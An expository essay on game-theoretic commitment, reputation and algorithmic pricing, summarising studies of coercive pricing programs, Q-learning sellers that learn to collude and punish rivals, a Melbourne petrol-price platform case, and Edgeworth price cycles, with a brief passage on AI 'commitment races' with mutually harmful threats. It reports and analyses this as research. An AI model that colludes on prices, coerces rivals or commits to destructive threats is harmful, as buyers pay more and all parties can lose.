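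Barring coincidences in the payoffs, the leader then earns at least as much as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. The Nash result follows because the leader can always commit to the probabilities it would have used in its favorite Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't imply that the leader will earn more than the follower, and most of its conclusions fail with three or more players.

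### A probability has to be learned from samples

Followers rarely see a leader's probabilities directly and have to estimate them from its past actions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who believes the leader is committed, watches a limited number of rounds and best-responds to the frequencies it has seen.

In one example, the leader plays its first action with probability p. It earns p if the follower estimates this probability at one half or less, and −p otherwise. If the follower knew p exactly, the leader would choose p = 1/2 and earn 1/2. But when the follower estimates p from samples, the estimate lands above one half about half the time, so the same choice earns about 0 on average. A longer record doesn't help, because the estimates get closer to one half but still fall on both sides of it.

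Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this kind of loss persists in any game where the leader has two actions, its best commitment is a mix, and its payoff jumps at exactly that mix. The mix that is best in theory leaves the follower on the verge of switching to another reply. The leader can remedy this by giving up a little of the theoretical payoff and choosing a mix further from the point where the follower would switch.

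Suppose the follower in Conitzer's table watches 100 rounds. If the leader plays D 51% of the time, the follower sees D in fewer than half the rounds about 38% of the time and wrongly plays L. The leader then earns about 1.7 on average, less than the 2 it would get by always playing D. If the leader instead plays D 60% of the time, the follower makes this mistake less than 2% of the time, and the leader earns about 2.37.

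Muthukumar and Sahai show that the payoff from such cautious commitments approaches the Stackelberg value as the record grows. They also simulated random security games, in which a defender commits to probabilities of guarding five targets and an attacker learns them from samples. The cautious commitments did much better on average than the theoretically optimal commitment, even with long records. Leaders can't gain much by keeping followers confused, because any advantage from mistaken replies shrinks as the record grows.

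Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are an exception. In these games, the follower's correct reply is the worst one for the leader, so the follower's mistakes can only help the leader. A leader that commits to a single action avoids the sampling problem, because the follower sees the same action every round.

### A patient player can build a reputation instead

A player without a binding commitment can sometimes gain the same advantage through reputation. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. This belief guarantees the player a minimum payoff in every Nash equilibrium,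 and that minimum approaches the payoff from commitment as the player becomes more patient.

In Conitzer's table, for example, an opponent plays L only if it thinks the player is less likely than not to play D. Suppose the opponents start with a 1% belief that the player always plays D. Each time an opponent plays L and the player then plays D, later opponents' belief more than doubles, because a committed player was certain to play D and the opponent had thought D less likely than not. After six such rounds the belief exceeds 64%, and every later opponent plays R.

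A player who plays D every round therefore earns 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth at least 1.88 per round, compared with 1 in the simultaneous game. Even an uncommitted player can get this by behaving as a committed one would, if it cares enough about the future to accept the early losses.

*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends the result to opponents who see only noisy evidence, and to commitments that involve randomizing, as long as the evidence is good enough to identify the player's strategy over time. Bagwell's argument that a little noise can destroy the leader's advantage is therefore weaker when opponents can consult a long record.

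But noisy evidence also gives the player room to cheat. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, discusses later work showing that reputations of this kind are temporary, since opponents eventually learn that the player isn't committed. The two results are compatible because a patient player can collect large gains before that happens. For a reputation to work, opponents must also know that they are still facing the same player. The record of one version of a pricing program is weak evidence about the next version.

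### Committing to a fast reaction rule

A reaction rule lets an agent reward or punish the other side's choices, and the rule is more powerful if the agent can react before the other side can act again. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a market in which firm A runs a pricing program and firm B does not. B knows how A's program will react. B can change its price only at the start of each period, and it maximizes its profit for that period alone.

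In the model, A's speed is α, the share of each period during which A's response is in force before B can act again. If B can reprice every hour and A responds after 15 minutes, α is 3/4. The firms price simultaneously when α = 0, and A responds instantly when α = 1. A can gain this kind of advantage by seeing prices sooner or by changing them sooner.

In the model, commitment is the probability that A stays locked into its program for another period, multiplied by A's discount factor. Suppose B reprices daily, A rewrites its program about once a month, and A hardly discounts the future. Commitment is then about 0.97, and A's future profits under the program together count about 29 times as much as today's profit.

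A chooses a target price for each firm. It starts each period at its own target and stays there if B charges B's target. If B charges anything else, the program switches to a punishment price, which in the main version is A's best response to whatever B charged. B goes along only if no other price b would earn it more:

B's profit at the targets ≥ (1 − α) × B's profit from b against A's target price + α × B's profit from b against A's punishment price

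In Brown and MacKay's main example, production costs nothing and each firm's sales equal 1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price).

| What A has | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither speed nor commitment** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Full commitment only** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| **Instant reaction only** | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
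| **Both** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| **Joint monopoly, for comparison** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A is an ordinary price leader if it has only commitment, and a follower if it has only speed. It earns more as a follower, as is usual in price competition. Neither feature alone raises prices by more than 14%, but together they roughly double prices and raise A's profit by 61%.

B accepts a price of 2.15 because it can't earn more by undercutting. If B undercuts with a price b, A's program immediately charges (2 + b)/3, which is A's best response. B's most profitable price against that rule is 1.14, which leads A to charge 1.05 and gives B a profit of 0.76. B also earns 0.76 at the target. A has set the targets so that B is just willing to accept them, and A keeps almost all of the extra profit.

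Speed makes the threat against B effective, but A also needs commitment because it is tempted to cheat too. If B charges 2.15, A could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn about 1.44 in that period, instead of the 1.21 it earns at the target. A firm that could rewrite its program every period would do this, and B, anticipating it, wouldn't charge 2.15.

### Who pays for the coercion

B earns slightly more than it would in simultaneous play, so by that benchmark A doesn't exploit B. Compared with joint monopoly, B's profit is about a quarter lower and A's is about a fifth higher.

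Buyers lose most, paying about twice as much as in simultaneous play and buying about a third less. Brown and MacKay find that buyers can be worse off than under joint monopoly, because A wants B's price to be so high that B's customers switch to A. The collusion index is about 0.94 here, slightly below the joint monopoly value of 1, even though buyers are worse off.

A can gain without perfect speed. With full commitment, A earns more than B once α exceeds about 0.4, and more than its joint monopoly profit once α exceeds about 0.5. B's price rises above the monopoly level only when α exceeds roughly 0.8. The effect is weaker with more competitors, but even with ten slower rivals, prices under instant reaction and full commitment are 18% higher than under simultaneous play.

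The results also depend on the punishment. If A can punish by cutting its price to cost, which is harsher than a best response, it can push prices higher still. If A instead instantly matches whatever price B sets, both firms charge the joint monopoly price, however weak A's commitment is, because matching removes B's reason to undercut.

The assumption that B ignores the future matters more. A short-sighted B accepts any target that pays at least as much as its best deviation today. A forward-looking B might refuse to charge 2.15 until A rewrote its program. The coercive outcome is still an equilibrium in that case, but Brown and MacKay can no longer rule out other equilibria. A fast, committed firm might therefore take less from a rival prepared to resist than it takes from the compliant rival in this example.

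Speed may also depend on when rivals are inactive. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) quotes a repricing vendor as saying that most competitors adjust prices during business hours, so a seller with a predictable schedule gives others a known window in which it won't respond. The paper suggests that sellers might protect themselves by updating at random times.

### The rival need not know about the rule

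B doesn't need to know the program either. In an extension, Brown and MacKay replace the informed rival with one that sees only its own prices and profits. This rival compares its results from the last two periods and moves its price in the direction that raised profit. When both firms learn this way and price simultaneously, they end up at the competitive price of 1.00.

Under a simpler rule, A starts each period at its target price and then changes it to a fixed fraction of B's price. Whenever B tries a lower price, A's price falls too, so B gains fewer customers than it otherwise would. B learns that low prices earn little and keeps raising its price. If A reacts instantly, B settles at a price of 1.73 and earns about 0.87, while A settles at 1.60 and earns about 1.07. B earns more than under the harsher rule, and neither firm charges more than the monopoly price.

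In a simulation with α = 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods, much faster than with the Q-learning algorithms of Calvano and colleagues. But B's task is also far simpler, because A's rule is fixed and only B has to learn. Prices still reached the same level on average when demand shifted randomly in ways B couldn't see.

### What happened when a petrol retailer lost its view of rivals

Commitment can also come from being slow. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) cites work by Andreoli-Versbach and Franck (2015) on the Italian petrol market, where rare, large price changes served as a commitment and helped firms coordinate. The best evidence on unequal speed comes from an Australian competition case, which *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) analyzed using daily prices from individual stations.

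Five large petrol retailers in Melbourne shared their prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a private platform called Informed Sources. The competition regulator sued in 2014 because it believed the platform helped them coordinate. Coles, one of the five, left the platform in April 2016 under a settlement. The platform responded by sending people to record Coles's prices once a day, at 63% of its stations at first and later at 82%. This let the other four retailers keep following Coles's prices, while Coles could no longer follow theirs as closely.

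Byrne and colleagues treat this as a change from simultaneous pricing to a market in which Coles leads. After the change, margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) rose by 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, against an average of about 11 cents over the whole period. Coles also changed its prices much less often. In the first tenth of each price cycle, the average number of price cuts at its stations fell from 1.7 to 0.5, while its rivals cut as often as before.

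The gains went mostly to the followers. Coles's estimated profit rose by 4% and its rivals' profits by 38–77%. The share of Melbourne survey respondents who usually bought from Coles fell from 44% to 30%. The researchers estimated the extra profit at 33 million Australian dollars a year, although the regulator had expected the settlement to increase competition.

The same paper's simple model of price leadership predicts gains of 12.5% for the leader and 56% for the follower. Ordinary leadership can therefore explain most of the pattern, and the data don't show whether the faster retailers were also coercing Coles.

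The "before" period is also a doubtful benchmark for competition. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a later study by Byrne, which found that the retailers had used the platform to coordinate prices, raising margins by about 30% over seven years. Coles's departure may therefore have changed how the retailers colluded, as well as who moved first. Coles's prices also began to diverge in March, a month before its contract ended, possibly because it had already lost access to the data. Still, Coles changed its prices less often, as one would expect if no longer seeing rivals' prices made it harder to react to them.

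Byrne and colleagues suggest that, even if leaving the platform was profitable, no retailer left earlier because each would have preferred a rival to leave first. In their model, the follower's gain is four and a half times the leader's. In a follow-up paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn that removing only one firm from such a platform may not disrupt coordination.

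### When both sides bind themselves

In Brown and MacKay's model, only one firm can commit to a program. If two agents both try to lead, they can end up with incompatible commitments. The standard example is Chicken, in which each player can yield or insist.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A visibly binds itself to insist before B has chosen, B does best to yield, so A earns 4 and B earns 1. B could have earned the 4 by binding itself first. If each binds itself to insist before seeing what the other has done, both earn nothing.

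Each agent has a reason to bind itself before the other does, which some AI safety researchers call a commitment race. Both may therefore commit very early, when they know least about each other and about what a reasonable agreement would look like. Careful thought can become a disadvantage, because the other agent may bind itself in the meantime. Two capable agents could make hasty commitments and then have to carry out threats that hurt them both.

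Brown and MacKay mention a milder race, in which firms compete to reprice faster than their rivals. They cite research on high-frequency trading, where such races can waste investment. A commitment race can also destroy the payoff the agents are competing for.

The damage from clashing commitments depends on the punishment they require. Suppose both firms in Brown and MacKay's market install the coercive program, so that each charges 1.93 and demands 2.15 from the other. Neither firm meets the other's demand, so both programs punish. If the punishment is a best response, prices fall from 1.93 to 1.31, then to 1.10, and on toward 1.00, where each firm earns the ordinary profit of 0.75. If the punishment is to price at cost, both firms earn nothing for as long as the programs stay locked. A harsher threat earns a firm more if only that firm makes it, but reduces both firms' profits further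 if they both do.

One reply to the argument is that an agent often does better to check whether its opponent is already bound before binding itself. If the opponent is bound, the agent can yield and earn 1 instead of 0. But an unbound opponent may bind itself during the check. If the chance of that is 10%, checking is still better whenever the chance that the opponent is already bound is above about 23%. The pressure to commit without checking is therefore strongest when commitments are quick to make and slow to verify.

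An agent can also refuse to reward commitments meant to exploit it. If A knows that B will insist even against a bound opponent, A has nothing to gain by binding itself to insist. In experiments by Huck and colleagues, the human followers who punished high output behaved somewhat like B. But the refusal is itself a commitment, and if A binds itself anyway, both earn 0. Two agents that each refuse to accept less than their fair share can clash in the same way if they disagree about what is fair.

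The agents could also use a shared signal to decide who yields. If both watch the same coin toss and the loser yields, each earns 2.5 on average. If they randomize separately, in equilibrium each insists half the time, they collide in a quarter of rounds, and each earns only 2 on average. The coin-toss rule is a correlated equilibrium because neither agent gains by breaking it once the coin has landed. It works only if neither agent has bound itself before the toss. Agents that can read each other's programs can also make their commitments depend on each other's.

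Most commitments can eventually be revised, which can limit the damage from a clash. If an owner can rewrite its pricing program after a week and gives way then, it loses at most a week's profit. But each owner would rather wait for the other to give way, and if both wait, the clash can continue after both are free to change their programs.

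## How seeing past actions and changing actions at the same time sustain cooperation

Agents that cannot bind themselves can still cooperate if they meet repeatedly and each can see what the other did before. In the market where the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, two firms that produce 3 units each share the monopoly output and earn 18 apiece. But if firm 1 cheats by producing 4.5 units, its best response to firm 2's 3, the price drops from 6 to 4.5, firm 1 earns 20.25 and firm 2 earns 13.50.

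Suppose both firms use grim trigger, so any output above 3 units leads them to produce 4 units each (the Cournot quantity) in every later round. A cheater then gains 2.25 once and earns 16 instead of 18 from the next round on. With a discount factor of γ, the later losses are worth 2γ/(1 − γ) today, so cheating isn't profitable if γ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. If four firms shared the monopoly output, they would need a discount factor of at least 0.61.

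Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If firm 2 finds out about the cheating only after two rounds, firm 1 collects the extra 2.25 twice before its losses begin. The condition becomes γ² ≥ 9/17, so γ must be at least 0.73. With a delay of ten rounds, γ must be at least 0.94.

Neither firm needs a binding commitment to carry out this threat, because producing 4 units is the best response to a rival that produces 4. But the punishment also lowers the punisher's own profit by 2 per round, so after a betrayal both firms would gain by going back to 3 units. A firm that expects its rival to forgive in this way has little reason to keep to 3 units in the first place.

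### What the folk theorem promises

The folk theorem applies to the duopoly as it does to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with a different minimum payoff, which is the lowest profit a rival can force on a firm that responds as well as it can. In the duopoly this minimum is zero, because a rival that produces 12 units drives the price to zero whatever the firm does. Patient firms can therefore sustain an equal split of the monopoly profit, a split of 30 and 6, and even outcomes worse for both firms than the Cournot equilibrium. To sustain a payoff below the Cournot profit of 16, firms need a harsher punishment than a return to the Cournot equilibrium.

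The theorem holds only if the relationship is open-ended. If both firms know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for what it does in that round, so both produce 4. Because they will produce 4 in the last round whatever happens, neither can be punished for what it does in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The theorem's simplest version also assumes that everyone sees past actions perfectly, which firms often can't do.

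### When a low price might be bad luck

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that see the market price but not each other's output. Suppose the price is normally 12 minus total output, but in one round out of ten demand is weak and the price is 10.5 minus total output. If both firms produce 3 units in a weak round, the price is 4.5. Firm 2 would see the same price if demand were normal and firm 1 had cheated by producing 4.5 units instead of 3.

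If firm 2 always attributed a low price to weak demand, firm 1 would cheat in every round. In Green and Porter's model, the firms deter this with temporary price wars. They hold output down as long as the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they produce more for a while and then start cooperating again.

In the example, suppose any price below 6 starts a price war in which both firms return to roughly the Cournot quantities. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shortest war that deters cheating lasts two rounds. With wars of that length, the firms spend about a sixth of all rounds fighting, even though neither ever cheats. Poor observability therefore reduces the profits from cooperation even where it doesn't prevent cooperation. It also means an outsider who sees a price war can't conclude that the firms have stopped colluding.

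### Taking turns

All these firms act at the same time. When agents take turns, each one's action stays fixed while the other decides. How this affects cooperation depends on the game.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If they choose simultaneously in every round, they can stay at B forever, because a player who expects the other to choose B gains nothing by switching alone. If they alternate instead, a player who switches to A gives up 1 for a round but cannot switch back before the other player replies. The other player then earns 2 immediately by choosing A and 0 by staying at B, so it chooses A. The first player therefore earns more over time by switching than by staying at B if the discount factor is above one half.

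Lagunoff and Matsui (1997), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, proved more generally that if players have identical payoffs, only one can move at a time and they are patient enough, every equilibrium with credible plans gives them the best payoff. This rules out the many other equilibria that repeated games usually have. The result depends on the players having identical payoffs.

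In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who sees the other cooperating can earn 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. An agent that switches to cooperation on its own therefore risks exploitation, and permanent defection remains an equilibrium when players alternate moves. To cooperate, the players need rules that reward cooperation and punish defection, and those rules must still work after mistakes.

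Taking turns changes which rules sustain cooperation. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", a player repeats its last action if the other cooperated and changes it if the other defected. When both players use this rule and move simultaneously, a single mistaken defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both return to cooperation. When they take turns, cooperation never recovers on its own. The table shows the moves in order, starting with the mistake (C is cooperation and D is defection).

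| Rule that both players follow | Alternating moves after one mistake |
|---|---|
| **Copy the other's last move (tit for tat)** | D, D, D, D, D, D, D … |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | D, D, C, D, D, C, D … |
| **Copy, but forgive a third of defections** | D, D, D, C, C, C, C … (a typical case) |

With the forgiving rule, the mistake leads to two further defections on average before someone forgives it. Nowak and Sigmund (1994), in *The Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution in the alternating game favors generous rules like this one, whereas win-stay, lose-shift does well in the simultaneous game. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, worked out every equilibrium among strategies that remember one round. Cooperation still evolved under a wide range of conditions in their simulations, but none of the strategies that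 supported it was evolutionarily stable, so other strategies can gradually displace them.

An agent trained to cooperate in simultaneous rounds may thus do badly once it has to take turns, even against a copy of itself.

### Algorithms that learn to punish

A learning algorithm starts without a plan for punishing cheaters and has to find one by trial and error, as the Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020 did. With two sellers, their collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the settings tested. At one representative setting, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

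To see what held prices up, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single round, then let both carry on as they had learned. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price about 13% from a starting price of 1.78. Both then gradually raised their prices again, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it by about 3–4%. Unlike the firms in the duopoly example, the algorithms never learned to punish forever, because they experimented at random so often that one of them would soon have triggered a permanent punishment by accident.

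The index fell to 0.16 when the algorithms put a weight of only 0.35 on the next round. It was also low when they had no memory of past prices. Both results fit the theory that threats sustain cooperation.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues then tested Green and Porter's problem in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020). They used the quantity duopoly above on a larger scale, with an average of 300 instead of 12. Demand varied at random, and in the main treatment each algorithm saw only the last market price. The table gives the collusion index.

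| What the algorithms see | Constant demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Demand from 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both past outputs** | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| **Past price only** | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Hiding outputs made little difference when demand moved only slightly. Imperfect monitoring caused an estimated loss of about 9 percentage points, after allowing for the other effects of variable demand and of a simpler memory. The loss was roughly twice as large with wider swings in demand, but the algorithms still kept most of the gain from colluding.

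These algorithms remembered only one round, so they couldn't count how long a price war had lasted. They learned to produce more when the last price was lower. After the first reaction the price recovered a little, so the next reaction was milder, and this continued until output returned to the collusive level. Both cheating and weak demand set off these price wars, as in Green and Porter's theory.

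Cooperation also depends on whether both sellers have the same information. In Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Q-learning sellers could observe whether demand was high or low before setting a price. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) had argued that cheating is most tempting in a boom, so moderately patient firms should reduce the temptation by charging less then. Ye's moderately patient algorithms learned to do this. But when only one seller could observe demand, the other responded to its low boom prices as if they were cheating, and the resulting price wars lowered prices in both booms and slumps.

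### High prices without any threat

Some learners settle on high prices even though they have no memory and so cannot punish anyone. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how this happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each have $2 and can keep it or put it in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each earns $3.60 if both contribute and $2.00 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player earns $1.80 and the other earns $3.80.

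Each Q-learning algorithm keeps just two estimates, one for contributing and one for keeping the money, and updates only the one for the action it took. This produces a cycle:

1. While both contribute, occasional experiments show each algorithm that keeping the money pays slightly more.
2. One of them switches. The other now does badly by contributing and soon switches too.
3. Both now earn little from keeping the money, and each updates that estimate in almost every round, so it falls quickly.
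4. The estimate for contributing hardly changes, because they rarely try it. It still reflects the time when both contributed.
5. The estimate for keeping the money drops below it for both algorithms at about the same time, and both go back to contributing.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The algorithms make the same error at the same time, and the error happens to be profitable. Neither algorithm is rewarding or punishing the other.

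More exploration can stop it, because the algorithms then keep checking the neglected action. If the two start with identical estimates, they always end up keeping the money once the share of random choices reaches

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8 that is two thirds of all choices, and at g = 1.2 it is 18%. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. If the algorithms couple, they contribute at least half the time.

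Another remedy is to update both estimates at the same speed, for instance by telling each algorithm what the action it did not take would have earned. Algorithms that learn this way avoid the trap because this information removes the error behind coupling. Seeing a rival's past prices, by contrast, makes punishment possible.

Algorithms without memory don't always develop coupling, since the ones Calvano and colleagues tested priced almost competitively. One difference is that these algorithms explored heavily at first and then gradually stopped, while Banchio and Mantegazza's kept exploring at a constant rate.

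### What happens when the clocks drift apart

In the coupling cycle, both algorithms return to cooperation together. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos studied what happens if they can't return at the same time. Earlier simulations had sellers update prices either simultaneously or in strict turns, as in Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021). Real shops reprice when stock runs low or website traffic jumps, which can happen at different times for different shops.

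In the model, two Q-learning sellers set new prices at random times and keep them fixed in between. Each seller has a clock that follows a Poisson process, meaning that it is equally likely to ring at any moment, however long ago it last rang. When one seller's clock rings, that seller updates its price, and the other also updates with probability q. They always update together at q = 1 and update independently at q = 0.

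In practice, this number can measure how reliably a seller's software detects a rival's price change and responds with its own, or the share of events, such as a jump in demand, that lead both sellers to reprice. A marketplace that processes its sellers' price changes could set the number itself.

Conjeaud and colleagues combined the clocks with three information conditions: each algorithm sees none of its rival's prices, the rival's average price since the algorithm's own last update, or the rival's current price. They used the same market as Calvano and colleagues did in 2020.

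| What each seller sees | Always updating together (q = 1) | Updating independently (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | High prices, unless exploration is frequent | Prices near the competitive level |
| **Rival's average price** | High prices, with punishments | Little collusion and hardly any punishment |
| **Rival's current price** | High prices, with punishments | High prices, with punishments |

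Another experiment shows why the sellers with no information need to move at the same time. The researchers gave them only two prices, high and low, and had them update simultaneously 100,000 times. The sellers went through the expected phases of joint high and joint low prices. When the researchers then switched them to independent clocks, the estimated values of both prices fell, and the sellers ended up charging the low price most of the time.

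When sellers revise their prices on independent clocks, a seller that abandons the low price raises its price while its rival's is still low. It loses customers, learns that the high price is bad and lowers its price again before the rival has moved. The lone switch gives the rival a reason to keep its price low, whereas in Lagunoff and Matsui's coordination game a lone switch to the better action gave the other player a reason to follow. Whether asynchronous revision helps or hurts cooperation therefore depends on the other agent's best response to a lone cooperator.

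Sellers that see each other's current prices don't need this coincidence, because they can respond to a price cut whenever their next turn comes. An average price is probably less useful because it mixes prices from before and after the cut.

To detect punishments, the researchers forced price cuts on the trained algorithms and recorded the next 30 updates. They did the same with untrained algorithms and had a clustering program try to tell the two groups apart. The program succeeded consistently when sellers saw current prices, but mostly failed at low values of q when sellers saw averages. The experiments with information about the rival used ten training runs for each value of q, with two sellers and one learning method, so the contrast between the conditions is more trustworthy than any exact level.

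### Is the collusion an artifact?

Several researchers doubt that we can learn much about real markets from simulated collusion of any kind. Abada and Lambin (2023), whose work Lee cites, argue that prices look collusive only because the algorithms stopped exploring before they had learned to compete. Bichler and colleagues describe later work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough didn't collude. They also report a finding by Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022) that collusion breaks down when algorithms trained in one market are used in another.

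According to Conjeaud and colleagues, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that algorithms "punish" price increases as well as price cuts, and do so even when they have learned prices below the competitive level. Such punishment can hardly have developed to protect high prices.

Calvano and colleagues' 2020 results suggest that too little exploration is an incomplete explanation for cooperation between algorithms with memory. Their algorithms tended to earn the most after exploring extensively, though too much exploration eventually lowered profits. More exploration also made it more common for both algorithms to play a best response to each other. After a small forced price cut, both cut their prices further before recovering, which is hard to explain as a drift back to where they started. Too little exploration is a much better explanation for algorithms without memory, where Banchio and Mantegazza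 derived the amount of exploration that ends the cooperation.

A more serious problem is that the algorithms learn slowly. If prices change hourly, the 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed at mid-range settings would take 97 years. In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but too slowly to matter to the firm. They also object that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm. A real firm could choose different software, and would if that let it exploit a rival's algorithm during training.

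Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replied with a faster method, soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. Some pairs of sellers reached high prices backed by punishments within 50,000 rounds, about six years if prices are set hourly.

The reply only partly succeeds. The average collusion index was about 0.30, while sellers that picked prices at random would have scored 0.40. In 36% of Frick's tests, a seller that undercut its rival for one round gained nothing from it. But that share had been 41% early in training, when prices were still close to the competitive level, so the share alone is weak evidence of collusion. The price paths in the tests where undercutting gained nothing are better evidence, because they show a punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices.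 In the other tests, undercutting usually gained the seller only hundredths of a percent.

### Two petrol rules and one adoption study

Petrol markets offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, to help drivers compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues report a long dispute over the scheme's effects but say that most academic evidence points to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany instead let stations choose when to change their prices but made them disclose each change as it happened. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, found that this increased competition.

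Conjeaud and colleagues treat the contrast as support for their results, since only the rule that synchronized price changes seems to have raised prices. But the two schemes also differ in ways other than timing. Stations in Western Australia must keep their price for a day, which is a form of commitment. German stations can see each other's current prices, and under that condition simulated collusion survived without synchronized updates. The simulations also hold customers' behavior fixed, so they leave out the benefit that drivers get from comparing prices, which may explain the German result better than timing does.

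*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that margins in German two-station markets rose 28% when both stations had adopted pricing software, but didn't change significantly when only one had. This fits mutual learning better than Brown and MacKay's account of coercion, in which a single fast firm is enough to raise prices.

Margins also rose gradually, over a couple of years according to Frick. Q-learning would take far longer if prices changed hourly. The stations may have used better algorithms, or started with software that already contained useful rules. If they did learn to collude, they did so without a shared schedule for changing prices, while seeing each other's prices in real time.

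## When actions cycle and never settle

Most of the cooperating agents described so far settled on steady actions, apart from occasional price wars. Other agents keep cycling through a recurring pattern. Sellers may undercut each other step by step until one of them raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again, which economists call an Edgeworth price cycle. Learning agents may circle an equilibrium because each keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy. Agents may also take turns on purpose, so that each gets the better outcome part of the time.

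In the game of Chicken, two players who take turns insisting and yielding average a payoff of 2.5 each, the same as if a shared coin toss decided who yields. Neither gains by breaking the schedule in any single round. Price cycles and learning cycles continue without such a schedule because each move gives the other agent a reason to make the next one.

### Why sellers undercut each other and then raise prices

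Edgeworth described price cycles in 1925 among firms with limited capacity. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, Maskin and Tirole (1988) showed that cycles can arise without capacity limits if two firms take turns setting prices. In their model, each firm keeps its price fixed while the other moves. The goods are identical and cost nothing to make. At a price of p, buyers want 1 − p units, and they all buy from the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices are equal.

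In the main example, the firms can charge any multiple of 1/6 from 0 to 1, and the monopoly price is 3/6. If we multiply all profits by 36 to get whole numbers, a firm that has the market to itself earns 9 at the monopoly price, 8 at 2/6 or 4/6, and 5 at 1/6 or 5/6. Each firm's reaction rule depends only on its rival's current price. The table shows two rules, each of which is an equilibrium if both firms follow it and are patient enough.

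| Rival's current price | Firm's reply in the cycle | Firm's reply with a constant price |
|---|---|---|
| **1 or 5/6** | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| **4/6** | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| **3/6** | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| **2/6** | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **1/6** | 0 | 1/6 or 3/6, at random |
| **0** | 0 or 5/6, at random | 3/6 |

Suppose the firms are in the cycle and the rival charges 3/6. A firm that matches this price earns 4.5 now, while a firm that cuts to 2/6 earns 8. The rival will cut its price at its next turn even if the firm matches, so matching gives up current profit without keeping the rival at 3/6. Each firm undercuts because it expects the other to do the same, which makes both expectations correct.

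Once the price reaches 0, neither firm earns anything and both want it to go back up. The firm that raises its price to 5/6 sells nothing at first, because its rival is still charging 0 and then undercuts it at 4/6. As prices fall again, the firm that raised its price earns 14 in total (9 at 3/6 and 5 at 1/6), while its rival earns 16 (8 at 4/6 and 8 at 2/6). Each firm would therefore like the other to go first, but they earn nothing while they wait. In equilibrium they randomize, and a very patient firm facing a price of 0 raises its price about 70% of the time. Each firm averages about 2.33 per period over the cycle, roughly half of the 4.50 it would earn if both stayed at the monopoly price.

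The same firms could stay at the monopoly price of 3/6 by following the other rule. If one of them cuts its price to 2/6, it earns 8 immediately. Its rival then cuts to 1/6, and the first firm earns nothing. The first firm can end the price war by returning to 3/6, but it earns nothing in that period either. It has then made 8 over three periods, instead of the 13.50 it would have made by staying at 3/6. Raising the price above 3/6 doesn't pay either, because the rival won't follow and will take all the customers.

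The payoffs and the firms' patience don't determine whether prices settle or cycle. Maskin and Tirole prove that both types of equilibrium exist when firms are patient and price steps are small. They also argue that firms able to renegotiate would abandon any price war for something better, which would leave the constant monopoly price as the only symmetric equilibrium.

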